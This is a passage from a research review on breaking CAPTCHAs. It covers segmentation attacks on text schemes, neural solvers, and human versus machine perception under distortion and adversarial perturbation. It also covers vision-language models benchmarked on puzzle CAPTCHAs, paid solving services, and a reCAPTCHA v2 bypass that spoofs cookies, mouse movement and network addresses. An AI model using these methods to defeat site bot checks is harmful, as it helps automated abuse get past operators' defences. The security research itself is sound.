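That design, with later refinements, protected Microsoft's sign-up pages for several years. In 2008 Yan and El Ahmad, in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, showed that a program could separate its characters without machine learning. Each image held eight capital letters and digits in dark blue on light grey. Thick arcs lay between the characters, thin arcs crossed them, and thin arcs in the background colour cut through them. Yan and El Ahmad designed the attack using 100 images from Microsoft's website and tested it on another 500.

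They illustrated the attack with an image from a Microsoft document that rated its resistance to segmentation as "hard", the top grade. It went through these steps:

1. **Black and white.** The program turned every pixel darker than a fixed threshold black and the rest white. A background arc had cracked the second character, a T. The program repaired it by filling gaps one pixel wide, though this also joined two of the arcs.
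2. **Vertical cuts.** It counted the black pixels in each column and cut wherever a column had none. This gave two chunks.
3. **Colour filling.** It picked a black pixel, coloured everything connected to it, and repeated this with a new colour until no black pixels remained. The first chunk contained six separate objects and the second contained five. Some were characters and some were arcs.
4. **Removing arcs.** It kept any object with a closed loop, since letters such as A and B have loops and arcs do not. Among the rest, it deleted an object in the second chunk that had 50 pixels or fewer, too small for a character. It then deleted objects that lay above or below the others, because the characters always stood side by side. The empty columns left behind divided the picture into four chunks.
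5. **Counting.** Every image had eight characters, and four chunks can hold eight characters in only five combinations of sizes. Three of the chunks were wider than 35 pixels, so each probably held more than one character. That left two combinations, 3-2-2-1 and 2-2-2-2. The second chunk contained three objects, which ruled out 2-2-2-2. The program concluded that the chunks held one, three, two and two characters, in that order.
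6. **Even cuts.** The last two characters were still joined, so the program cut that object in half. It now had eight pieces in the right order.

The attack segmented 92% of the 500 test images correctly and took about 80 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer. Yan and El Ahmad did not run a recogniser on the pieces. Microsoft's own research had put recognition at 95% or better per character, so they estimated the success rate on whole tests as

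$$0.92 \times 0.95^{8} \approx 0.61$$

Each of the eight recognition steps succeeds 95% of the time, so all eight succeed together about 66% of the time. The 61% estimate was far above Microsoft's target of 0.01%, and Yan and El Ahmad thought it was conservative because the characters in their images were less distorted than those in Microsoft's experiments.

The attack worked because the false candidates did not look enough like real ones. Microsoft had kept the thick arcs from touching the characters so that people could read the test, which let the program remove the arcs. Every test also had eight characters, so the program could look for a fixed number of pieces. A designer could fix either weakness, but moving the arcs onto the letters would make the test harder for people as well.

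Yan and El Ahmad used variants of the attack on other websites. Their estimated success rate was 60% on a Yahoo scheme with lines through the characters. Yahoo replaced that scheme in March 2008 with one that crowded the characters together and varied their number. The program could often estimate the number of characters from the width of the text, and its estimated success rate on the new scheme was 26%. Google's CAPTCHA also crowded its characters. Colour filling alone segmented 12 of 100 Google images, which gave an estimated overall success rate of 8.7%. Google appeared to have fixed this weakness before the paper was published.

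Yan and El Ahmad concluded that crowding was the most promising defence, provided no gaps remained between characters. But crowding also made text harder for people to read, because a crowded "cl" can look exactly like a "d". Yan and El Ahmad expected CAPTCHAs to improve as ciphers had, with each successful attack leading to a stronger design.

### Fifteen live schemes in 2011

Bursztein and colleagues built one program, Decaptcha, and ran it on the CAPTCHAs of 15 popular websites and services. They paid people online to label 11,000 images from each. The reported results are for a version trained on 500 images of each scheme and tested on 1,000 new ones. The program could skip images, and the table gives the percentage correct among the images it answered.

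| Main defence against segmentation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Confusing background or colours | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
| Lines across the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
| Crowded characters | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |
| None listed | Wikipedia 25% |

The program broke 13 of the 15 schemes under the 1% standard, seven of them without a new algorithm. Backgrounds gave the least protection, because designers had to make the text stand out for people. The games company Blizzard placed letters over screenshots from its games, but the program could try each possible text colour in turn and delete everything else.

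Crowding worked only if the rest of the design was unpredictable. Every eBay test had six digits of similar width, so the program could guess where to cut even though the digits overlapped too much for it to find the boundaries between them. Google and reCAPTCHA, a service Google ran for other websites, varied the number and size of their characters. Bursztein and colleagues recommended that other operators do the same, and that they keep a spare design ready in case an attacker broke the current one.

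The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011) reported that Authorize and Digg had switched to reCAPTCHA, one of the two schemes that had resisted the study's attacks. The study's effect on other operators is hard to trace. Bursztein told CRN, in *CAPTCHA Security Weak On Popular Websites*, that operators are not very open about what they do with their CAPTCHAs.

Decaptcha's scores of zero on Google and reCAPTCHA were weak evidence that those schemes were secure, because another team might already have had a solver that worked. *A Survey on Breaking Technique of Text-Based CAPTCHA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2017) lists another attack from 2011 that scored about 47% on a Google scheme and 33% on a version of reCAPTCHA. That attack located letters by features such as the dot on an "i" or the loop in an "o", which remain visible even when the letters touch.

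### Segmentation and recognition in one step

All the staged solvers had to choose where to cut before identifying the characters, so each new way of joining characters required a new cutting routine. In 2014, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues removed this weakness in *The End is Nigh* by using the recogniser to evaluate the cuts.

Their program follows the upper and lower outlines of the text and marks the points where the curve changes direction. It joins upper points to lower points to form many possible cuts, most of them wrong. It then takes each piece between two cuts that is a plausible width for a character and scores how closely it resembles a labelled example. A piece that contains half of one letter and half of the next usually gets a low score. Finally, the program assembles pieces into sequences that span the image, and each sequence counts toward an answer with a weight that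 depends on its scores.

Trying every cut was slow, and early versions could take nine hours on a 12-letter image. For a four-letter image from the Chinese search engine Baidu, the program scored 8,820 pieces in about four minutes. Discarding unlikely cuts reduced this to 1,192 pieces and four seconds, but accuracy fell from 21% to 17%. Training the program on a person's corrections of its mistakes more than made up for the loss.

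Bursztein and colleagues handled lines across the text without a separate cleaning step, by adding "piece of line" to the list of characters the recogniser could report. Accuracy on Baidu's CAPTCHA then rose from 9% to 17%, roughly double, before any of those corrections.

They tested the finished program on about 1,000 new images from each scheme. They retrained it for each one but changed none of its settings:

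| Scheme | Best earlier result | Joint solver |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2011 design | 5% | 38.7% |
| Baidu, 2013 design | 51% | 55.2% |
| CNN | 16% | 51.1% |
| eBay | 43% | 51.4% |
| Wikipedia | 25% | 28.3% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 design | 40.4% | 22.7% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 design | none listed | 22.3% |
| Yahoo | none listed | 5.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for reCAPTCHA, 33.3%, than its detailed results do. Both figures are well above 1%. The one earlier attack that did better on reCAPTCHA was specific to that scheme and could not solve CNN's.

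Two of the operators had changed their designs between 2011 and 2013. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the joint solver did better on them than on the old ones. reCAPTCHA distorted its text more aggressively, but the solver's success rate barely changed. The redesigns may have hindered solvers that relied on particular cutting rules, but they gave almost no protection against one without such rules. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the 2011 study's web page that both its attacks and its design guidelines are obsolete.

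Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had already eliminated the step of cutting the image into characters in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013). Their neural network, built to read house numbers in street photographs, takes in the whole image and outputs the number of characters and the identity of each. Chen and colleagues give its success rate on reCAPTCHA as 99.8%. It needed a very large training set, which Google, as the operator of reCAPTCHA, could get more easily than an outside attacker could.

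Later work needed less training data. The start-up Vicarious had announced a CAPTCHA solver in 2013 without technical details, and George and colleagues at the company published the method in *Science* in 2017. Their recursive cortical network represents each letter as an outline whose parts can shift slightly. It searches for a set of letters, some partly hidden behind others, that explains the edges in the image. They trained it on clean letters in suitable fonts instead of large numbers of labelled CAPTCHAs, and it solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs.

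Ye and colleagues generated synthetic training data in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver* (2018). They trained one neural network to draw imitations of a website's CAPTCHA and a second to tell the imitations from real ones, until the second could no longer do so reliably. Because the answers to the imitations were known, they could train a solver on as many as it needed. About 500 real, labelled images were then enough to adapt the solver to the real scheme. They applied the method to 33 schemes, including 11 then in use on popular websites.

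These results do not fit convergence, because adapting a solver to a new design became easier. In 2004 an attacker needed a hand-written cutting routine for each scheme, but by 2018 a few hundred labelled images were enough. However, Bursztein and colleagues remarked in 2014 that reproducing their solver would cost more than paying people to solve CAPTCHAs, so spammers had little reason to use it.

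### Random distortions and computed perturbations

In all these experiments, the solver's designers had examples of the distortions before the test. The networks that recognised warped letters well had trained on letters warped in the same way. Yan and El Ahmad's program needed no training, but they designed it after studying 100 of Microsoft's images. The results show that a fixed generator offers little protection once somebody builds a solver for it. The closest equivalent for a VLM's owner is an attacker who keeps using the same kind of visible noise or pattern, so that the owner can collect examples and train on them.

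The success rates are averages over randomly generated images, whereas an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation against a particular model. A solver that reads 99.8% of randomly distorted images could still misread almost all of them if someone used its weights to compute a small change to each one. No operator in these experiments tried this, so the solvers' success against warping, arcs and crowding is not evidence that they would have withstood such changes.

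## Measurements of human and machine perception

A program can read distorted text as well as people do and still see very differently from them. Three differences are easy to confuse:

- Average accuracy on distorted images decides whether a text CAPTCHA works.
- Worst-case sensitivity is how far a small, computed change to an image can mislead whoever reads it. It decides how much an attacker gains from adversarial perturbations.
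- Skill at multi-step visual tasks, such as clicking scattered icons in a given order, is what many newer CAPTCHAs test.

People once led programs in all three. They have lost their lead on distorted text, but experiments still find gaps in the other two.

### Single characters under increasing distortion

Microsoft's researchers made segmentation the hard part of their CAPTCHAs after finding that a neural network could read badly distorted letters once it knew where each letter was. In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested people on the same task. They showed 44 employees of a large software company, aged 21 to 58, boxes that each contained one capital letter or digit, leaving out I, O, Q, 0 and 1 because they are easy to confuse. Participants identified ten characters at each distortion setting, taking about 19 seconds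 per set of ten. The network read new characters from the generator that had produced its training data.

Each of the seven experiments increased one kind of distortion from mild to severe. Local warp ripples the strokes of a character, and global warp bends and stretches the whole shape. Foreground arcs match the colour of the text, while background arcs match the background and so cut characters into pieces.

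| Distortion | Settings | People | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local warp | 20 to 80 | Very accurate up to 40, poor from 60 | Above 99.5% up to 60, above 96% at 80 |
| Global warp | 120 to 300 | Above 85% throughout | Slightly better than people |
| Thin arcs | 0.5 to 2.5 | Accurate up to 1.5, then a quick decline | Above 95% throughout |
| Thick arcs that may cross the character | 0.5 to 2.5 | Accurate at 0.5, then a rapid decline | Also declines, but stays ahead of people |
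| Thick arcs that never cross the character | 0.5 to 2.5 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thin background arcs | 0.5 to 2.5 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Thick background arcs | 0.5 to 2.5 | Few errors below 1.5, then a mild decline | Almost no change |

The network did at least as well as people in every experiment, and its lead was largest where the distortion was strongest. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because it was trained on the same distortion it was tested on and the participants were not, although a real CAPTCHA solver can be trained the same way. People are also used to reading letters in words, where the neighbouring letters help.

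Human tolerance of warped text seems to come from fast, automatic reading. In *Deciphering CAPTCHAs*, Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues (2012) showed 24 French readers distorted words from reCAPTCHA for 50 milliseconds each. The readers then immediately saw a clearly printed string of letters and had to decide whether it was a real word. They were faster and made fewer errors when the distorted word matched the printed one. The speed-up was smaller than after a normally printed word, but 50 milliseconds is too short to work out letters one by one.

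### How people do on whole CAPTCHAs

A website visitor has to get every character of a CAPTCHA right. In *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) took 5,000 images from each of 13 popular schemes and paid three people online to answer each one. All three gave the same answer for only 71% of the images. The researchers did not know the correct answers, so they estimated accuracy from agreement, counting three correct answers when all three matched, two when two matched, and one when all three differed. By this optimistic rule, people were right 87% of the time. They took an average of 9.8 seconds per image.

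The table compares their estimates with the scores of Decaptcha, the program that Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell described in 2011. Some operators may have changed their CAPTCHA designs between the two studies.

| Scheme | Average time for people | People correct | Decaptcha correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 6.8 s | 98% | 66% |
| Blizzard | 9.3 s | 95% | 70% |
| Skyrock | 7.9 s | 95% | 2% |
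| Baidu | 7.1 s | 93% | 5% |
| eBay | 7.3 s | 93% | 43% |
| Digg | 8.2 s | 92% | 20% |
| Slashdot | 7.7 s | 87% | 35% |
| Google | 9.7 s | 86% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA | 11.9 s | 75% | 0% |

The two schemes that Decaptcha could not solve, Google's and reCAPTCHA, were also the slowest and least accurate for people. But a scheme could stop this program without being hard for people, since Decaptcha almost always failed on Skyrock and Baidu, which were nearly as easy to read as Authorize. This protection could weaken as solvers changed. By 2014, a solver that no longer relied on fixed rules for cutting images into characters could pass the same Baidu design 39% of the time.

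The human estimates seem realistic. In one week of November 2009, eBay's visitors passed 98.5% of 14 million CAPTCHAs, according to the company's records, compared with 93% in the study. Bursztein and colleagues thought eBay's visitors did better because they could ask for a new image if the first looked too hard.

An average also conceals differences between visitors. Native speakers of English took 9.4 seconds over reCAPTCHA's words, and other people took 12.8.

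Anyone who fails must try again, which adds to the delay. If one attempt takes $t$ seconds and succeeds with probability $a$, the expected time to get through is

$$\frac{t}{a}$$

For Microsoft's scheme, with $t$ = 13 and $a$ = 0.8, that comes to 16.3 seconds.

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten kinds. Three of the ten used distorted text. The researchers did not have the answers to these, so they again measured agreement among participants. Agreement was 84% for four plain distorted characters, 62% for moving characters and 50% for characters partly hidden behind shapes. Many mismatches came from confusing capital and small letters, and ignoring case raised the three figures to 93%, 90% and 73%. Distorted text typically took 9 to about 15 seconds to solve.

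Searles and colleagues compared these results with the best published solvers, which read distorted text with up to 99.8% accuracy in under a second. The solver figures come from other papers that used different images, so the exact margin is uncertain, but it is wide. Programs also matched or beat people on the newer tests for which the researchers had both figures. In Google's image version of reCAPTCHA, people chose the right pictures 81% of the time, and a published solver did so 85% of the time.

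### The legibility ceiling

The legibility ceiling is the most distortion an operator can add before too many genuine visitors fail. Suppose a test has eight characters, errors on different characters are independent, and the operator wants people to pass 90% of the time. People must then read each character correctly with probability

$$0.9^{1/8} \approx 0.987$$

To meet Microsoft's limit on automated success, a distortion must hold programs to about 32% accuracy per character while leaving people at 98.7%. Microsoft's experiments on single characters found no distortion that came close. Wherever the network's accuracy fell, people's accuracy had fallen at least as far, so stronger distortion would have blocked real visitors before it blocked programs.

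Crowding the characters together helped designers for a few more years, but the same limit applied. Once solvers could handle whole images, making text harder to read no longer improved security.

People may give up on CAPTCHAs that they are able to solve. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started the tasks gave up, although they were being paid. Those who were given the CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of the second version of reCAPTCHA, reports that 40% of participants found its picture puzzles annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for its checkbox. Google had earlier tried to make distorted text easier. In *Easy Does It*, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues describe two new text schemes they designed for the company with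 usability as the main aim, starting from a test with over 27,000 people.

### Predictive features that people do not use

An adversarial perturbation can fool a model while being much smaller than the distortion needed to make an image illegible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right label, even if people can't see it. Some of these patterns are faint, so a small change to the image can reverse them.

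They defined this for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image $x$ into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ from the set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

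A non-robust feature helps a model classify unmodified images, but a small perturbation can make it misleading. For example, a faint texture might score 0.2 on average for cats and −0.2 for dogs, which helps a model tell them apart. If a perturbation within the budget can shift the score by 0.5 in either direction, an attacker can lower the average cat's score to −0.3, below the average dog's. The shape of the ears might be just as useful and much harder to reverse without a visible change.

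The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, the researchers picked a class at random, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it accordingly. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. For example, a picture that plainly shows a dog may be labelled "ship". The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95% for a network trained normally.

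In a stricter version, all images in a given class received the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible objects would lower its test score. The network still scored 44%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal *Distill* with a counterexample: perturbations that fool one network but that a new network learns nothing useful from. Some adversarial perturbations therefore do seem to be just bugs. Both kinds can exist, and the kind that Ilyas and colleagues found helps to explain transfer, because networks that learn from similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint patterns. In their tests, transferred perturbations worked best on the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

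If this account is right, training for higher average accuracy will not by itself make models see as people do, because the faint patterns improve accuracy on ordinary images.

### Small perturbations that sway people

Computed perturbations can make people more likely to misclassify images they see only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed large perturbations (ε = 32/255) against a group of image classifiers and showed the perturbed images to people for about 60 to 70 milliseconds. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes when the perturbation pointed to the wrong class than when the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it. Both versions changed the pixels by the same amount, so lower image quality alone does not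 explain the extra mistakes.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed participants two versions of one picture side by side, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. People and models therefore share some sensitivity to these patterns.

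The effect on people was small, however. When participants had to choose between two pictures, they were slightly more likely to choose the one the perturbation favoured. They did not see a cat in a picture of a vase, whereas a classifier may confidently report one. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, as an attacker can through a model, so both studies relied on perturbations transferring from artificial networks to people. A perturbation computed for human vision might have a larger effect.

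Larger models have come somewhat closer to people on this measure, at least when trained for it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues scaled up adversarial training and reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks at ε = 8/255. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. They also showed people a sample of the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some perturbed images no longer looked like their original class. The remaining gap between the model and people on these tiny photographs was therefore about 16 points. It may be much wider for a VLM that takes in large images and answers in free text.

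Studies comparing people with multimodal models more often use visible effects than computed ones. *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) includes CAPTCHAs that hide Chinese characters or letters in visual illusions. People read the Chinese characters correctly 99.5% of the time, while 11 VLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 49%. On the letters, people scored 99.9% and the models under 1%, though there were only 26 of these images. The models missed many of the hidden shapes despite having been trained on vast numbers of images with human descriptions.

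### Vision-language models on newer CAPTCHAs

Many newer CAPTCHAs ask visitors to click, drag, match or count. Luo, Li and colleagues built 225 such puzzles of 20 types for *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025). They left out distorted text because simple classifiers could already read it. People passed 93.3% of the time, while the best of nine AI models, OpenAI's o3, passed 40% of the time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, used 378 puzzles from the same collection to find out which types resist. They tested seven model configurations, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 18 types:

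- Eleven types were broken, meaning that the models averaged more than 40% on a single try. Most of these tasks ask the solver to recognise or match something, for example to choose the pictures of a given animal. At 40% per try, a solver has a 78% chance of passing within three independent tries.
- One type, clicking on a particular geometric shape, was borderline at about 30%.
- Six types stayed below 20%. They involve clicking icons in order, placing a dot at the end of a path, choosing the largest area, selecting every patch that contains an object, matching a rotation, and adding up dice.

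The models' explanations suggest that they often failed because they located things imprecisely. In one puzzle, GPT-5 described the path correctly but clicked more than 700 pixels from its end. In another, it set out a sensible method for adding up the dice in six panels and added correctly, but got 92 instead of 69 because it had misread the dice.

Two solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-5's score on rotation matching from 0% to 50%, but its scores on four of the other hard puzzle types stayed at 0%. The examples did harm in the patch puzzles, because GPT-5 described the picture from an example instead of the one in the puzzle it had to solve.

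Wang and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign an easy puzzle. The solver had to click within 15 pixels of every visible eye instead of choosing pictures of an animal. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on the new version, at 23%. The researchers argued that people would find the task natural, but they did not compare the models' scores with a human pass rate.

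Models may score this low only because they have had little practice. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on 16,000 generated puzzles of eight types, rewarding it for marking the relevant parts of the image before it acted. It solved 82.9% of new puzzles, compared with 47.4% for the best general model, Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 87.5% on clicking icons in order and 86% on rotation matching, where GPT-5 scored 3.5%. It also solved 71 of 100 CAPTCHAs taken from live websites. Precise location again mattered, as the model succeeded in 16% of attempts when it had marked fewer than a fifth of the relevant regions and in 91% when it had marked more than three-fifths.

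*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent comparison with people. It rebuilt the 20 types from *Open CaptchaWorld* as 50,000 new puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on ten other kinds of task. The table gives the date and best result of each test.

| Test | Date | People | Best general model | Model trained on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
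| *Open CaptchaWorld* | May 2025 | 93.3% | o3, 40.0% | none |
| *COGNITION* | late 2025 | not compared | GPT-5, 60.7% | none |
| *CaptchaMind* | May 2026 | not compared | Claude Sonnet 4, 47.4% | 82.9% |
| *HLL* | June 2026 | not compared | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% | none |
| *CaptchaArena* | September 2026 | 94.1% | best of three, 69.2% | 71.7% |

The rows in the table use different puzzles and different ways of controlling the page, so they do not form a single trend. The two tests that share the same 20 puzzle types suggest that models improved, from 40% to 69% in 16 months, while the human score hardly changed. The three general models in the later test were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. All the models in the table came out before the autumn of 2026, so the strongest current ones probably do better.

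A puzzle's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. GPT-5 solved none of the dice puzzles in *COGNITION* but 42% of those in *CaptchaMind*. CAPTURE contains more than 61,000 images, but most of its model scores are multiples of 1/21 or 1/38, which suggests that each model answered only a few dozen images of each type. The models averaged 1% on jigsaw puzzles and people scored 88%, which is strong evidence of a gap at the time. With so few images, a ten-point difference between two models on the same test would mean very little.

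Designers can still find puzzles that separate people from programs. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduced 27 families of puzzles on which people scored close to perfect and AI agents passed less than 10% of the time. Its designers built the puzzles to defeat such agents, so the gap does not show that the puzzles will keep working. Solvers have often caught up quickly after training. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that training on generated puzzles raised open-weight models' scores by 11 to 15 points on 26 real CAPTCHA types that were not in the training data.

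### How the three gaps come apart

Song and colleagues' results show that a model can read text perfectly and still struggle with a task that needs several precise actions. The table gives success rates for five leading models on uncluttered pages. The ordered-icon task requires the model to click icons in a given sequence, and tile restoration requires it to put a scrambled picture back in order.

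| Model | Text | Ordered icons | Tile restoration | Average of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.5% | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 28.3% | 53.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 25.3% | 36.5% | 70.0% |
| Grok 4 | 97.8% | 32.5% | 15.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 22.3% | 0% | 35.4% |

Four of the models read every text sample correctly, so a text CAPTCHA could not have distinguished them, even though their averages over all ten tasks ranged from 35% to 90%.

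High average accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-case sensitivity. In 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 3.5% after the researchers perturbed them using PGD at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the perturbed photographs to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on the unaltered ones to 87.3%. People failed on rippled letters that Microsoft's network read almost perfectly, yet perturbations that ruin a classifier's accuracy barely affect them.

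A model can improve at multi-step tasks without any change in how it turns pixels into vectors. Zhang and colleagues raised a 9-billion-parameter VLM's score from 11.4% to 70.5% by retraining only its language model, leaving the vision encoder and projector unchanged. Much of the improvement had little to do with vision. Before training, the model averaged 57% on the four puzzle types that submit an answer automatically, but no more than 0.5% on any of the 16 types where it had to press a button to submit. Larger models from the same family did no better without the training.

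The training did not change the encoder, so a perturbed image would produce the same visual tokens as before. The retrained language model might respond to those tokens differently, but nothing in the training taught it to resist them. A better CAPTCHA score therefore does not mean that the model has become harder to mislead with a perturbed image.

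## What happened to CAPTCHAs on working websites

By 2010 spammers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for about a tenth of a cent each. Operators have since replaced distorted text with photographs and, increasingly, with scores they compute from a visitor's browser, behaviour and account history.

### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

Krebs on Security (2010), a blog about computer crime, described a service called Captchabot that used low-paid workers in China, India and Eastern Europe to solve its customers' CAPTCHAs. Customers paid about $1 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs, and only for correct answers. The service claimed a success rate of at least 80%. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that another service, KolotiBablo, told its workers that the real earnings came from recruiting many other workers.

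Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the market for CAPTCHA solving, which sold both software and human labour. In a review of the study, Anderson (2010) mentions that workers gave two correct answers to CAPTCHAs in Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. The researchers concluded that a CAPTCHA is an economic impediment to an attacker, not a technological one. One of them, Stefan Savage, told NPR that CAPTCHAs "do not keep the bad guys out" (UC San Diego, *CAPTCHA Project on NPR Weekend Edition*, 2010).

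Suppose an attacker tries stolen passwords on a login page, and one in 500 works. At $1 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs solved, the test adds 50 cents to the cost of each hijacked account. That stops an attacker who can sell an account for 10 cents but not one who can sell it for $5. Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs were worthwhile because they reduced how often operators needed more expensive and intrusive checks, according to a passage quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010).

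A harder puzzle does not help much against paid workers. If it takes twice as long to solve, the price per solution may double to a fifth of a cent, but every genuine visitor also spends twice as long on it.

Prices for solving CAPTCHAs have stayed low. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven services that charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, depending on the type. The busiest, 2Captcha, has about 1.2 million users a month. Customers send a puzzle's details to all seven in the same way and don't need to know whether a person or a program solves it. Some services return answers within 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests automation, while others take 40 to 90 seconds for the same type of CAPTCHA, which would fit human workers.

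Nobody knows precisely how many CAPTCHAs the solving services handle. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that the solving market is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. At $1 per 1,000, even the lower figure would pay for about 13 million CAPTCHAs a day. They also cite the security company Kasada, which infiltrated 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk. In 65% of the attacks, the groups used solving services and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Of the targeted organisations, 85% already had some form of bot detection.

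### From distorted text to photographs

In December 2014 Google launched a version of reCAPTCHA that started with a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". In *I'm Not a Human*, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis write that Google made the change because programs could read text CAPTCHAs, which had also become too complex for people. Google switched off its distorted-text service in March 2018.

Clicking the checkbox, now part of reCAPTCHA v2, mainly triggers a background check in which Google evaluates the visitor's browser, its cookies and its history. Trusted visitors get a tick immediately, and everyone else gets a picture puzzle. In one kind, the visitor picks out the matching photographs from a grid of nine. In the other, the visitor sees a single photograph cut into 16 squares and selects every square that contains part of an object, such as a motorcycle.

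These puzzles use few kinds of object. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) collected 1,000 puzzles from live websites and found only 13. Bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars accounted for more than 76% of the puzzles. By comparison, EZ-Gimpy, which programs beat in 2003, used 561 words. Photographs of a bus vary far more than distortions of a printed word. But image recognition was improving quickly for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs, and attackers could use the results.

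### Attacks on live image CAPTCHAs

The first major attack on the new system exploited both the pictures and the background check. In *I Am Robot*, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016) used neural networks to label the photographs, and their program solved 70.78% of the puzzles at about 19 seconds each. They also found that Google's risk analysis relied mainly on tracking cookies, and that an attacker could create at least 63,000 valid cookies a day from a single network address, as *Dazed & Confused* recounts. Google showed no pictures to a browser it trusted enough, so an attacker could try to gain that trust instead of improving the program's image recognition.

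Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, measured how much this trust is worth. Their bot used YOLOv8, a publicly available family of image-recognition models, partly retrained on about 14,000 labelled pictures. They kept the vision models the same and changed how the bot presented itself to Google:

- A VPN gave it a new network address for each run.
- Simulated mouse movement, in straight lines or smooth curves, replaced clicks that happened without any movement.
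- Cookies and browsing history came from a real person's browser, which was logged in to a Google account.

The researchers counted how many puzzles the bot had to complete before Google let it through. Rows two to five of the table each differ from the row above in one way.

| Condition | Average puzzles | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No VPN, no mouse movement | 19.1 | 9 | 194 |
| VPN added | 19.2 | 13 | 91 |
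| Straight mouse movement | 9.7 | 7 | 60 |
| Curved mouse movement | 8.4 | 5 | 58 |
| Real cookies and history | 2.7 | 2 | 8 |
| Human, same conditions as the row above | 3.5 | 2 | 15 |

The average fell from about 19 puzzles to fewer than three, although the bot had not become better at recognizing images. The VPN did not lower the average, but without it the bot passed about 20 times and then faced an apparently endless series of puzzles. The researchers stopped that experiment after roughly 200. Moving the mouse halved the average, and whether it moved in curves or straight lines made no statistically significant difference. The gap between the bot and the human was not statistically significant either.

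Plesner and colleagues report solving 100% of CAPTCHAs, meaning that the bot eventually got through, not that it answered every puzzle correctly. Its classifier's top guess was right for 82% of individual pictures, and the bot skipped some puzzles about objects that its other model had not learned. The experiments used 50 to 100 runs per condition on Google's demonstration page, and the human comparison involved one person. A busy commercial site might use stricter settings.

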